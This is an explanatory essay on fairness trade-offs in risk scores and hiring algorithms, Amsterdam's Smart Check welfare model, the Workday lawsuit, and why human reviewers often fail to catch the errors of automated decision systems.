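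Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result about scores without any cut-off. In loan terms, let x be the average score of sound borrowers and y the average score of defaulters. If the score is calibrated, the scores in a group add up to its number of defaulters, so

(1 − p)x + py = p.

One might also want x and y to be the same in both groups, so that equally sound borrowers get equally good scores on average. If the base rates differ, the equation holds for both groups only when x = 0 and y = 1, so only a model that predicts perfectly can meet all these conditions.

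The bank still has several options under the theorems. In principle, it could give both groups a false positive rate of 10 per cent and a precision of 60 per cent, but it would then have to lend to 85 per cent of the defaulters in group A, compared with 40 per cent in group B. With a more accurate model for group A, it could instead match both of group B's error rates, but a refusal would then be right 86 per cent of the time in group A and 60 per cent in group B. Nobody has proved that the gaps must be large, and better prediction can shrink all of them. The same arithmetic applies to a human officer who sorts people into two piles, so it is no reason to prefer people to software.

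The theorems also take the recorded base rates as given. Records of reoffending usually come from arrests or charges, so heavier policing of one group can raise its base rate even if its members offend no more than others. Chouldechova adds that fairness is a social and ethical concept rather than a statistical one. The effect of a false positive depends on how officials use the score. Some agencies use risk scores to decide who gets extra support, so someone wrongly flagged may benefit.

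### Proxies for protected traits

A model can still treat groups differently when race or age is left out, because other inputs, such as an address or a list of past employers, can stand in for the missing trait. A learned model will use any input that improves its predictions. The hospital software that underestimated Black patients' needs had no input for race.

The hiring company pymetrics seemed well placed to avoid this problem. Its models assess job applicants on how they play online games that measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed, and the company tries to remove bias from each model. For *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026), Bommasani, Bana and colleagues obtained the company's records of about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. They applied the US four-fifths rule, under which a group's selection rate draws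 scrutiny if it is less than 80 per cent of the highest group's rate and the difference is statistically significant.

Across all positions combined, pymetrics passed. Its models recommended 52.5 per cent of Black applicants and 58.3 per cent of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90. When the researchers tested each position separately, 10.6 per cent of positions fell short for Black applicants, and these positions received about a quarter of all applications from Black applicants. For Asian applicants, 5.3 per cent of positions fell short, and these received about 15 per cent of applications from Asian applicants. If the models for those positions had recommended both groups at the same rate as the most selected group, about 11,500 more applications from Black applicants and 29,300 more from Asian applicants would have gone forward.

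A ratio below four-fifths does not prove unlawful discrimination, and only about 40 per cent of applicants had reported their race. But it is hard to see how an applicant could have reported the disparity. She would have had to know that performance in a game correlated with race in the model for this job, even though the vendor's overall figures looked acceptable.

### The outcomes of people who were refused

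All the calculations so far assume that someone knows which refused applicants would have repaid, which a bank does not.

In group B above, the bank lends to 800 people and sees 720 repay and 80 default. It cannot see whether the 200 people it refused would have repaid. Its false positive rate is zero if all of them would have defaulted, and 200 out of 920, or 22 per cent, if all would have repaid. For group A, where it refused 500 people and saw 300 repay, the same reasoning gives a range from zero to 62.5 per cent. The ranges overlap, so the bank cannot tell from repayment records alone which group it treats worse. The bank lacks this information as much as the applicant does, and publishing the model would not provide it.

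A lender does not see whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, so an old mistake can persist. Suppose loan officers used to refuse nearly all self-employed applicants. A model trained on the bank's records has few examples of self-employed people repaying, so it may treat them as a poor or uncertain risk. The bank then refuses them again, and the next version of the model has no better evidence. Statisticians can estimate whether refused applicants would have repaid by looking at similar applicants who were accepted, but this works only if the two groups do not differ in ways the records leave out.

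The bank could find out directly by lending to a random sample of the people its model rejects. At the gains and losses assumed earlier, its expected loss on 100 loans would be about 20,000 euros if each applicant had a 12 per cent chance of default, and 500,000 euros if each had a 60 per cent chance. The bank can therefore check its borderline refusals cheaply, but it would have to pay much more to discover a serious error about people far above the threshold.

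Employers face a similar problem. To build a model, pymetrics compared the game results of at least 50 current employees in a role with those of random people from its database. Such a model learns who resembles the existing staff, but it has no data on how well the people the employer rejected would have done the job.

### Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair fraud model

A welfare office can investigate any applicant, so it is better placed than a bank to learn the truth about people its model would reject. Amsterdam used this advantage when it developed Smart Check, a model for flagging welfare applications that might contain errors. In 2025 Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, published an analysis of the model based on the city's code, documents and test results.

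The city wanted to investigate fewer people, find problems in a larger share of those it investigated, and avoid bias against vulnerable groups. It chose an explainable boosting machine, a machine-learning model that lets people see how each input affects the score. The model used 15 inputs, none of which referred explicitly to gender or ethnic background. An application scoring above 0.56 went to an investigator, who could ask for bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home, but the city could not refuse a benefit on the score alone. The national algorithm register, algoritmes.overheid.nl, included a public description of the system.

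The city also consulted a participation council of residents and interest groups. According to openresearch.amsterdam, which published the city's account of the project, the council advised the city in March 2022 to stop. The council thought that treating year of birth as a sign of risk was discriminatory and that the city was processing too much personal data to catch a small number of irregularities. The developers removed inputs that might lead to discrimination and continued the project.

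The model's training data came from past investigations, more than half of which were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers under the existing process flagged only about 7 per cent of the people they dealt with. The labels also depended on caseworkers' judgement, which may have been harsher towards some groups. To test the model, the city ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and had experts re-examine the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants.

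Lighthouse Reports compared the original model's results for applicants with and without Dutch nationality.

| Share of applicants | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of everyone in the group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those with nothing to investigate (FPR) | 25.9% | 43.9% |

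The model looks harsher on Dutch applicants in the third row, because a larger share of the flags against them were wrong, but harsher on the other applicants in the remaining rows. As in the COMPAS dispute, the measures conflict because the groups have different base rates. The figures imply that 47 per cent of the Dutch applicants and 60 per cent of the others counted as worth investigating.

Amsterdam chose to equalise the second row, on the grounds that each group should carry an equal share of the burden of needless investigations. The choice is defensible, but it does not give honest applicants equal protection. If the city had wrongly flagged 15 per cent of each group, the false positive rate would still have been about 28 per cent for Dutch applicants and 37 per cent for non-Dutch applicants, because a smaller share of the non-Dutch group had nothing to investigate.

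By the city's measure, the model was about 30 per cent more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch nationality, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. The developers reweighted the training cases to correct this. Among cases worth investigating, they gave Western applicants more weight and non-Western applicants less, and they did the reverse among the remaining cases. The gap between Western and non-Western applicants nearly closed, but the gap in the share of flags that were wrong grew, as did the gap between full-time parents and other applicants, which nobody had tried to correct.

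Fairness theorems rule out equality between groups on every measure at once, but they allow a more accurate model to narrow several gaps together. Lighthouse Reports overstates them when it says that mathematics guarantees this kind of trade-off. Reweighting gives the model no new information about applicants, so it is more likely to shift errors from some applicants to others than to remove them.

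In the summer of 2023 the city used the corrected model on real incoming applications. The bias reversed. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than others, and 22 per cent more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It is unclear why, but a correction fitted to one year's applicants may not suit the next year's.

The two accounts disagree about how well the model worked. Lighthouse Reports found that investigations increased and the share that uncovered a problem hardly improved. It blames a threshold set too low for real applicants, which the city could have raised. The city's evaluation reported that the model seemed to do better than the old method, with fewer false positives, but could not determine whether it discriminated. The pilot had no comparison group to settle the question because the model had fully replaced the old process.

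In early November 2023, Hans de Zwart, an outside adviser, recommended ending the project because the city had not shown enough benefit to justify the risk of automating unequal treatment. The responsible alderman stopped it that month, and the city council agreed the following April. A feature on the Pulitzer Center's website quotes a critic who saw "unfixable problems" in using the model on real people, while the pilot's manager, Paul de Koning, had been proud of its potential to reduce bias.

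Amsterdam was unusually open, yet a woman whom the model wrongly flagged would still have seen only a request for documents or a visit. Data protection law prevented even the journalists from inspecting individual records, so they had to ask the city to run their tests and send back totals. The city found the reversed bias because it kept measuring after it thought it had solved the problem. Rotterdam, by contrast, told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether its fraud model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately.

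### When many employers share a model

Employers that share a model can all reject the same applicants, as lenders can, and the effect grows with the number of employers. If ten employers each reject half of their applicants independently, about 0.1 per cent of people who apply to all ten are rejected everywhere (0.5¹⁰). If all ten use the same score and cut-off, the figure is 50 per cent. Researchers call reliance on the same or similar models algorithmic monoculture. It arises partly because few organisations can afford to build their own system, as *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) notes.

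The pymetrics records show where a real market falls between the two extremes. The company's models did not recommend 41.8 per cent of applications on average, and in high-volume hiring that usually means no person considers the applicant. Among people who applied to four positions, 10 per cent got no recommendations, as did 4 per cent of those who applied to ten. If each position had independently rejected 41.8 per cent of its applicants, these figures would have been about 3 per cent and 0.02 per cent. The comparison is rough because some positions were stricter than others, but Bommasani and colleagues adjusted for that and still found significantly more people rejected from every position they applied to than chance would produce.

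Part of the explanation is that forty-two models served positions at more than one employer, so someone who applied to two employers using the same model got the same score twice. The company also reused an applicant's game results for 330 days, so different models that gave similar weight to those results would tend to give the applicant similar scores.

To see whether rejected people had just applied for the wrong jobs, the researchers had pymetrics run 939 applicants through 495 models. Every applicant received at least 52 recommendations. The researchers then simulated people applying only to positions that shared applicants with the ones they had actually chosen. An applicant needed 25 applications to bring the chance of being rejected from every position below 0.1 per cent, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

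These figures count people rejected everywhere, including some who may have been unsuited to all the jobs. The researchers did not measure whether the games predict job performance. They compared their results with an earlier experiment in which Patrick Kline and colleagues sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies. In that experiment, rejections across employers matched what independent decisions would produce. But Kline's team designed the applications to be about equally attractive, which removes one of the main reasons separate employers might agree. The contrast with pymetrics therefore probably overstates the effect of using a single vendor.

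Employers that buy from different vendors may still make similar decisions. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, 2022) found that models trained on the same data reliably produced more uniform outcomes, although results were mixed for systems adapted from a shared general-purpose model. Large language models learn from overlapping collections of text, and employers increasingly use them to sort applications. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) simulated firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, about 0.3 per cent of applicants would get no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, around 20 per cent got none. That share was somewhat higher when all the firms chose models from one company or chose the latest models.

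*Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) investigates when in training this agreement arises. The researchers tested ten language models from different developers, comparing the base version of each, which has only learned to continue text, with the post-trained version, which the developer has further trained to follow instructions and give useful answers. Each model chose between two realistic but invented candidates for a job in one of 76 occupations. The researchers varied one candidate's name and graduation date to signal race, sex and age, and ran each comparison 20 times, reversing the order of the candidates in half of the runs.

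Post-training made the models better at matching skills and experience to the job. It also made them agree more, and the share of candidates rejected by every model rose from 5.6 to 17.3 per cent. Among post-trained models, that share ranged from 12.2 per cent for the least affected demographic group to 21.7 per cent for the most affected, mainly because of age. Post-trained models were 3.6 per cent less likely than base models to choose older candidates, and the shift appeared in eight of the ten models. These were fairly small open models choosing between invented graduates, so the percentages may not apply to the larger systems that employers can buy. The direction of the result still matters, because a developer testing only its own model would see better hiring decisions and a small age bias, but not that its competitors' models had acquired the same bias.

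### Whether shared models leave more people out

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that the usual complaint about exclusion is mistaken. The jump in exclusion from 0.1 to 50 per cent assumes that each employer accepts everyone above a fixed cut-off, however many that is. Almost everybody then gets an offer under independent scoring, so the example assumes more jobs in that case. With a fixed number of jobs, the same number of people would go without one however applicants were scored.

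Their smallest case has three candidates and two firms that hire one person each, in turn. If the firms share a ranking, there are six possible rankings, and a given candidate comes last and goes unhired in two of them. If each firm has its own ranking, there are 36 possible pairs, and she goes unhired in 12. Her chance of missing out is one in three either way. A candidate whom both firms rank second can still go unhired if the firms have different first choices.

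This reply is strong for a single round of hiring but weaker over time. Suppose 100 people compete afresh for 90 jobs every year. With independent rankings, a given person's chance of missing out five years in a row is one in 100,000. With one shared, unchanging ranking, the same ten people miss out every year. Long unemployment damages health and savings more than a short spell does, so it matters whether the same people are left out each time. The reply also doesn't carry over easily to credit. Banks don't have a fixed number of loans, so a shared model that wrongly refuses sound borrowers can reduce the number of people who get one.

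The philosopher Kathleen Creel has argued, with Deborah Hellman, that shutting the same people out everywhere is unfair even if the shared model is accurate. She has also proposed that firms add some randomness to their screening, so that more applicants reach a human reader. Hedden and Raghavan doubt that reaching a human reader is worth much to someone who doesn't get the job. They also point out that discrimination may be easier to detect and correct in one shared model than in the combined effect of many.

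They take more seriously the objection that several imperfect models can correct one another's mistakes, while a single model repeats its own. A single model also tends to favour familiar kinds of candidate, so employers never learn how other kinds would have done. Combining many models into one could restore the advantage of using several, though they are unsure whether this is practical. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), which Raghavan wrote with Jon Kleinberg, had shown that sharing an algorithm carries risks even when no unexpected shock makes it fail.

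Monoculture is almost invisible to the person it affects. Rejections from ten companies look like ten separate opinions, even when they all came from one score. An applicant who does not know this may conclude that she is unemployable, or keep rewriting a CV that the model never reads.

### Mobley v. Workday

The main legal test of shared hiring software in the United States is a lawsuit against Workday, whose recruitment platform serves thousands of employers. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued in February 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs through the platform and was rejected every time. BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), citing a Reuters report, reports some rejections came within hours. His CV names Morehouse College, a historically Black institution, which the plaintiffs say could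 have revealed his race to the software.

The judge dismissed the claim that Workday intended to discriminate but allowed a claim of disparate impact, under which a neutral-looking practice may be unlawful if it disproportionately harms a protected group. Workday argues that its customers decide whom to reject. The US District Court for the Northern District of California had already found it plausible that the software was "participating in the decision-making process" by recommending some candidates and rejecting others, according to its *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025). One of the disputed features, Candidate Skills Match, extracts skills from the job advert and the application and reports the match to the employer as strong, good, fair or low.

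The May 2025 order let applicants over 40 join the age claim as a group. At that stage the plaintiffs needed only plausible allegations, and the order only required that notices be sent to people who might want to join. More than 15,000 people joined. Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit* reports that the court has also allowed claims under California law because Workday has its headquarters there. In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked to represent much larger classes of applicants, with claims based on race, sex, age and disability.

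Workday opposed that request on 10 November 2026 and asked the court to break up the age group. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises its filings. To belong to the age group, a person must show that Workday's AI "scored, sorted, ranked, or screened" them. Workday says there is no evidence of this for the overwhelming majority, because each customer chooses whether to switch the features on. It also says the plaintiffs describe the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not.

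That comparison gives some reason to doubt that the AI caused the rejections, but it can't settle the matter, because people who join a lawsuit over rejections will mostly report rejections, whether or not the employer used the AI features. Measuring an effect would require comparing how often older and younger applicants succeeded with the features on and with them off. Workday says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data they obtained contains no ages.

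A rejected applicant has little chance of supplying the missing facts, because she cannot see whether the employer had turned a feature on. A refusal within hours might come from a learned model or from a conventional rule that rejects anyone without a required licence. The court will hear both motions on 9 March 2027 and has not yet ruled on whether the software discriminated against anyone.

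## Why human reviewers miss machine errors

Organisations that use automated decision systems usually defend them by saying that people make or check the decisions. UnitedHealth says its physicians decide every refusal, Workday says its customers choose whom to reject, and Amsterdam had an investigator look into each application its model flagged. This defence works only if these people correct more mistakes than they introduce. Often they do not, and even careful reviewers can fail.

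### Review as an error filter

Suppose a system chooses between two outcomes in each case and gets a share e of cases wrong. A reviewer then checks every case. She catches a share d of the errors, but wrongly overturns a share f of the correct outputs. The final error rate is

e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f.

A human reviewer can miss a system's errors and also add her own by overturning correct outputs. Suppose the system errs in 2 per cent of cases, and the reviewer catches half of its errors but wrongly overturns 3 per cent of its correct outputs. Out of 1,000 cases, the system gets 20 wrong and she corrects 10 of them, but she also overturns about 29 of the 980 correct outputs. Her review raises the number of errors from 20 to about 39.

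This reviewer wrongly overturns just 3 per cent of correct outputs, but she adds more errors than she corrects because correct outputs outnumber errors by 49 to one. To break even, she could wrongly overturn no more than about 1 per cent. Review reduces the number of errors only if more than half of all overrides are right, but only about a quarter of hers are.

The same reviewer would improve a system that erred in 20 per cent of cases, cutting the errors from 200 to 124 per 1,000. With her skills, she adds more errors than she removes once the system's error rate falls below about 5.7 per cent. A review stage that once helped can therefore start to do harm after the vendor improves the software, even if the reviewers work as well as before.

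Some errors may be worse than others, but a simple count weighs them equally. When an insurer's reviewer sees only refusals, missing a wrongful refusal hurts a patient, while overturning a sound one costs the insurer money. Suppose the first mistake is five times as bad as the second. Without review, the 20 wrongful refusals count as 100 units of harm. With review, the 10 that remain count as 50 and the 29 mistaken overrides add 29, which makes 79. By this measure, review is worthwhile even though it produces more errors.

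Human review is also expensive. At five minutes per case, reviewing 10,000 cases a day would take about 104 people working eight hours each. Each person would see 96 cases, about two of which would be wrong. An employer that pays for only 26 reviewers leaves them 75 seconds per case.

### Why reviewers accept wrong outputs

Automation bias lowers the share of errors that reviewers catch. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that even highly motivated people cannot watch for a rare fault for more than about half an hour. Reliable systems make this worse, because someone who has seen a system succeed hundreds of times stops checking it closely, particularly if she has other work to do. The share of errors caught may fall as the system improves, but the formula holds d fixed and so does not include this effect.

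Professional experience gives reviewers limited protection against machine errors. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing by the European Data Protection Supervisor, describes a study in which 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI. When the suggestions were wrong, radiologists at every level of experience were significantly less accurate.

A related cause is anchoring, the tendency to adjust too little from the first figure or opinion one sees. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, tested it on 150 people in Spain. Participants read witness statements in three invented criminal cases and rated the probability of guilt as high, medium or low. They also saw an assessment attributed to an AI, which contradicted the evidence in the third case. One group judged each case before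 seeing the AI's assessment and the other afterwards.

Making reviewers commit to a judgement before they see the output may not stop them from following wrong advice. In the third case, 66.2 per cent of those who judged first gave the right answer, compared with 36.8 per cent of those who had already seen the wrong advice. But when those who had judged first saw the advice and could confirm or change their answer, many gave up the right one. Only 43.2 per cent of them ended up with the right answer, against 34.2 per cent in the other group at the same step, a difference small enough to be chance.

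Only 25 of the 150 participants accepted the wrong assessment, while 58 gave the right answer. The remaining 67 chose "medium", halfway between the answer the evidence supported and the machine's assessment. An organisation that counted every changed output as an independent judgement would have included those 67. In a second experiment, with 260 people and a scale from 0 to 100, participants who had seen wrong advice rated innocent defendants' guilt at 28 on average, compared with 18 among those who judged before seeing the advice.

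The participants were laypeople judging invented cases, and good advice helped them as much as bad advice hurt them. The effect also isn't limited to advice from machines. *Human supervision and decision-support systems* (Barot, 2024), a literature review for the French data protection authority, describes an experiment in which doctors received diagnostic advice labelled as coming from either an algorithm or a colleague. The more expert doctors rated the advice lower when it was labelled as an algorithm's, but its quality affected their diagnoses under either label. Barot suggests that the doctors had not formed their own view before reading the advice.

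Working conditions add to these tendencies. Barot reports that people with very little time to decide follow the algorithm closely to save mental effort. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI's marking of two exercises with 41 answers each, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every test, but found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the AI's particular weaknesses or concentrate on borderline marks.

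Disagreeing can also be risky for the reviewer. EDPS notes that operators may hold back from overriding a system because they fear the consequences if it proves right or feel unqualified to challenge it. Suppose a manager treats a mistaken override as four times as serious as a mistaken approval. If the reviewer puts the chance that an output is wrong at p, approving it carries an expected penalty of p, and overriding it carries one of 4(1 − p). Overriding is safer for her only when p is above 0.8, so a reviewer who is 75 per cent sure that the software is wrong protects herself by approving its decision.

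### When reviewers intervene in the wrong places

Reviewers who intervene freely can also make decisions worse. Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, asked 292 people in Switzerland, mostly students, to predict how American teenagers had ranked in a national maths test. For each of 20 teenagers, participants saw a profile with nine facts, such as family background and favourite subject. They could choose predictions from a statistical model or another person. The researchers selected the human predictions so that the two sources never differed by more than two percentiles. More accurate answers earned more money.

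The researchers randomly assigned 108 participants to a group in which the source each person had chosen made the final prediction. The other 184 saw their source's recommendation already filled in and could change it. Predictions were off by an average of 17.4 percentiles in the first group and 18.0 in the second, a small but statistically significant difference. Participants who could change the recommendation were nevertheless more confident in their answers.

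The reviewers were not rubber-stamping, since they changed 63 per cent of recommendations, but they were slightly less likely to change the least accurate ones. They changed 60 per cent of the least accurate quarter, which were at least 26 percentiles from the truth, and 64 per cent of the rest. Their changes to the least accurate quarter were also smaller, averaging 9.6 percentiles compared with 11.3 for the rest.

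Participants probably missed the model's errors because they had no information beyond what the model used. If a pupil who scored near the top has a profile typical of a middling one, the profile will mislead a human reader just as it misled the model. Participants also had no feedback on their answers and were judging a foreign school system. Experts might have done better, although Sele and Chugunova suggest they might have relied less on the recommendations and so lost accuracy.

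Participants also chose the algorithm over the equally accurate human more often when they could change its answer (about 73 per cent of cases) than when they had to accept it (66 per cent). An override button can thus make people more willing to adopt a system without improving its decisions.

### Admissions officers who were not swayed

Experienced staff do not always follow an algorithm's score. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), Lee, Alvero and colleagues ran an experiment during the 2021–22 admissions round of a selective US university. They built two similarly accurate models that scored each applicant's chance of admission from 1 to 10. The models used the same method but slightly different past data, and they gave different scores to 14,305 of the 19,545 applicants. For each application, admissions officers saw the score from one model, chosen at random.

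If officers had been anchoring on the score, they should have more often admitted applicants whose higher score they happened to see. The admission rate for these applicants was 0.42 percentage points higher, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The difference also did not grow consistently with the gap between an applicant's two scores.

The data rule out an effect much larger than one percentage point. But only about 4 per cent of these applicants got in, so a one-point increase would still improve an applicant's chances by roughly a quarter. Reviewers did not defer wholesale to the score, but it may have modestly influenced who got a place.

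Lee and colleagues also caution that their result does not show that officers oversaw the models effectively. The officers may have sensibly discounted small differences, or they may have paid little attention to the score, whatever it was. The university had presented the score as a rough guide to which files deserved attention and never used it as a cut-off. Officers also read recommendation letters and school reports that were not given to the models. These conditions may explain the result, but the researchers did not vary them. Since no admission decision is objectively correct, they also could not say whether ignoring the score was wise.

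### Child protection teams with information of their own

An experiment in Colorado gives better grounds for optimism. Child protection workers there must decide, often within minutes, which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. Grimon and Mills (2026), in *Better Together?*, studied a tool that scored each child from 1 to 20 for the likelihood of entering foster care within two years. The tool drew mainly on the family's past contact with the agency and did not use the new allegation, which the workers had just heard read aloud. Teams of about five people discussed each report and were entirely free to depart from the score.

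Between November 2020 and March 2022, the researchers randomly chose the households for which the teams could see a score. They followed the 4,681 children in the trial through statewide hospital records and combined six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment into an index of harm. The index was 0.05 standard deviations lower among children whose teams had access to the tool (p = 0.046). Hospital admissions involving an injury were 21 per cent lower, but this result fell just short of the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.068).

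The teams achieved this by getting better at telling which reports they could safely leave alone, not by investigating more families or favouring those with high scores. When the tool was available, the children they decided not to investigate came to less harm later. The teams' notes also mentioned siblings, custody and recent family changes more often. Grimon and Mills think the score saved workers the effort of piecing together a family's history, so they could focus more on the current allegation. Nearly all the benefit came in complicated cases, such as those where the teams expressed uncertainty in their notes.

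The trial compared workers who had the tool with workers who did not. It did not test the algorithm deciding alone, because that was neither legal nor practical. Grimon and Mills instead estimated what would have happened if the score had determined the investigations, and concluded that workers using the tool probably did better than the algorithm would have alone. This conclusion rests on modelling, so it is less secure than the randomised comparison. The trial's main effects are also only moderately certain, and it found no significant change in repeat reports or in removals to foster care.

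Observational research on child protection has produced similar findings. Lee and colleagues describe a study in which hotline workers were less likely to follow a risk score when the computer had displayed it incorrectly, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. Another study, in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, found that the algorithm alone would have produced a 20 per cent gap between the rates at which Black and white children were selected for investigation. Workers' decisions reduced the gap to 9 per cent.

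### Judges and their overrides

Courts are a harder test of human review, because judges have authority and extra information but often get little feedback. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed research on risk scores in bail, sentencing and parole. They concluded that the scores have had at most modest effects on decisions, that judges frequently override them, and that there is little evidence on whether the overrides help.

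In principle a judge could improve considerably on a risk tool's scores. A standard measure of these tools is the chance that they rank a randomly chosen person who goes on to offend or miss court above a randomly chosen person who does not. A coin toss scores 0.5 on this measure and a perfect tool scores 1. Six American pretrial tools scored between 0.64 and 0.73. A judge may notice relevant facts that the tool lacks, but she may also respond to a defendant's demeanour or her own tiredness, influences that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi treat as noise.

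The individual studies differ. In Virginia, according to Lee and colleagues, higher risk scores led to longer sentences, but judges were lenient towards young defendants with high scores and used the scores less over time. The expected gains in public safety did not appear. Another tool had little effect on bail decisions in a randomised trial, but the trial involved only one judge. In Kentucky, where risk scores set a recommended default for bail, judges widened a racial gap by departing from the default to impose harsher terms more often for Black defendants than for comparable white ones.

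Averages can conceal large differences between judges. In a 2023 working paper on bail, the economists Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang found that about 90 per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of these judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10 per cent outperformed the algorithm. They appeared to make more use of relevant facts that the algorithm lacked and to react less strongly to striking but uninformative events. Letting every judge override the algorithm therefore leads to mostly bad overrides, but a ban would lose the contribution of the judges who improve on it.

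### Oversight as an excuse

If many reviewers add little, a rule requiring human review may do harm by making a bad system seem acceptable. After surveying 41 policies on government algorithms, the legal scholar Ben Green argued in 2022 that people generally cannot perform the oversight these policies expect, and that the policies therefore help agencies justify adopting flawed systems. For example, an agency with a doubtful fraud model can add a caseworker and declare the problem solved. Green proposed that an agency should first have to justify using an algorithm at all, then produce evidence that its form of oversight works, and then submit the plan for public review.

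The reviewer may also take the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for an operator who absorbs responsibility for a failure she had little power to prevent, as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Many people blamed the operators for failing to realise that a valve was stuck open, but the light on their control panel showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, similarly warn that badly designed oversight of AI gives people responsibility without the means to prevent harm.

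Both arguments are strongest where the reviewer has no time, information or authority. The Colorado trial is evidence against any general claim that people cannot improve on an algorithm's advice, though Green could answer that few agencies run such trials before adopting a system. One could also reply that human review has purposes besides accuracy, such as hearing an explanation or recognising hardship that no rule anticipated. The participants in Sele and Chugunova's experiment strongly favoured keeping a human involved in important decisions, even though their own interventions had made the predictions worse. But serving these other purposes requires a reviewer who can act on what she hears, and the agency must still find out how many errors she catches.

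Gaube and colleagues respond by defining oversight more broadly. A radiologist may correct one report in real time, while developers watch for a decline in accuracy across thousands of reports and a compliance officer can order retraining. The later checks can catch patterns that no single reviewer could see, such as a higher error rate for one group of patients. They can also reduce the pressure on the individual reviewer, provided the organisation makes them substantive and doesn't just add more signatures.

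Operators relieved of all responsibility would have less reason to check anything. In *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance*, Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) propose a compromise in which an operator would take on full responsibility only after showing that she was able to take control. Until then, she would share it with the developers and the organisation that deployed the system.

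### Loss of skill

Reviewers usually learn to judge cases by deciding them. If software takes over those decisions, experienced staff may lose the skill that qualified them to review, and new staff may never acquire it.

The best-known medical evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied four centres in Poland that had introduced an AI to highlight possible growths on the screen. They compared examinations that doctors performed without the AI before and after its introduction. The share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 per cent to 22.4 per cent.

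This observational study compared two periods and did not randomly assign doctors to AI exposure, so changes in the patients or in the doctors' workload could account for part of the fall. The detection rate also does not show whether the doctors had lost the ability to recognise adenomas or had become less attentive without the highlighting. Either would endanger patients when the software was unavailable, but attention might recover faster than ability.

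Margondai and colleagues compare the study with research on other skills. People who had relied more on satellite navigation had poorer spatial memory when they had to find their own way, and the same pattern appeared in a three-year follow-up. In an experiment on essay writing, participants who had used a language model remembered less of their own text and still did worse when they later wrote without help. Margondai and colleagues call the evidence convergent rather than conclusive, because several of the studies are correlational or preliminary. They also accept that people relearn a skill faster than they first learned it. This helps a loan officer who can take a refresher course more than someone who must take over a vehicle in seconds.

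Oversight can deteriorate gradually. Suppose the reviewer in the first example starts with a better record, catching 80 per cent of errors and wrongly overturning 0.5 per cent of correct outputs. She reduces the errors from 20 to about 9 per 1,000. If years of approving outputs lower her detection rate to 40 per cent and raise her mistaken overrides to 1 per cent, the total climbs to about 22, slightly more than if nobody reviewed the outputs. Her override rate would fall only from about 2.1 to 1.8 per cent of cases, so a manager who watched only that number would see nothing wrong.

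### Conditions under which review helps

Faas and colleagues cite four requirements for an effective overseer, who must be able to change the outcome, know enough to recognise a problem, be in a fit state to act, and want to do the job properly. That motivation depends on the employer as well as the individual. In Medicare's WISeR trial, for example, clinicians review refusals on behalf of companies that earn more when they refuse.

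Independent information probably matters most. The Colorado workers had the new allegation, while the participants predicting maths results had only the model's inputs. A bank could give its underwriter the applicant's explanation for a missed payment, or let her phone the applicant. It could also have her record a judgement before she sees the score, so that the score does not influence it. Since Agudo and colleagues found that people often abandon a correct first judgement, the bank should send disagreements to a second person rather than ask the underwriter to reconsider alone.

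Human reviewers need authority they can use in practice. In 2020, England's exam regulator used an algorithm to adjust school-leaving grades after the pandemic prevented exams, and about 40 per cent of students received lower results than their teachers had predicted. The EDPS notes that the regulator had an external advisory group that had no power to change how the algorithm was used. Legal tests of whether human involvement is meaningful also depend partly on this power.

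It is easier to give reviewers enough time if they review fewer cases. Suppose the system with 10,000 daily cases and 200 errors can flag 1,000 doubtful cases, which contain 120 of the errors. Ten or eleven people could review them at five minutes each. If they were as accurate as the reviewer in the first example, they would correct 60 errors and introduce about 26, leaving 166 errors in total. Reviewing all 10,000 cases would have left about 394. The gain depends on how well the system identifies doubtful cases. High-confidence errors would not be flagged, so some reviewers should still examine a random sample of the remaining cases.

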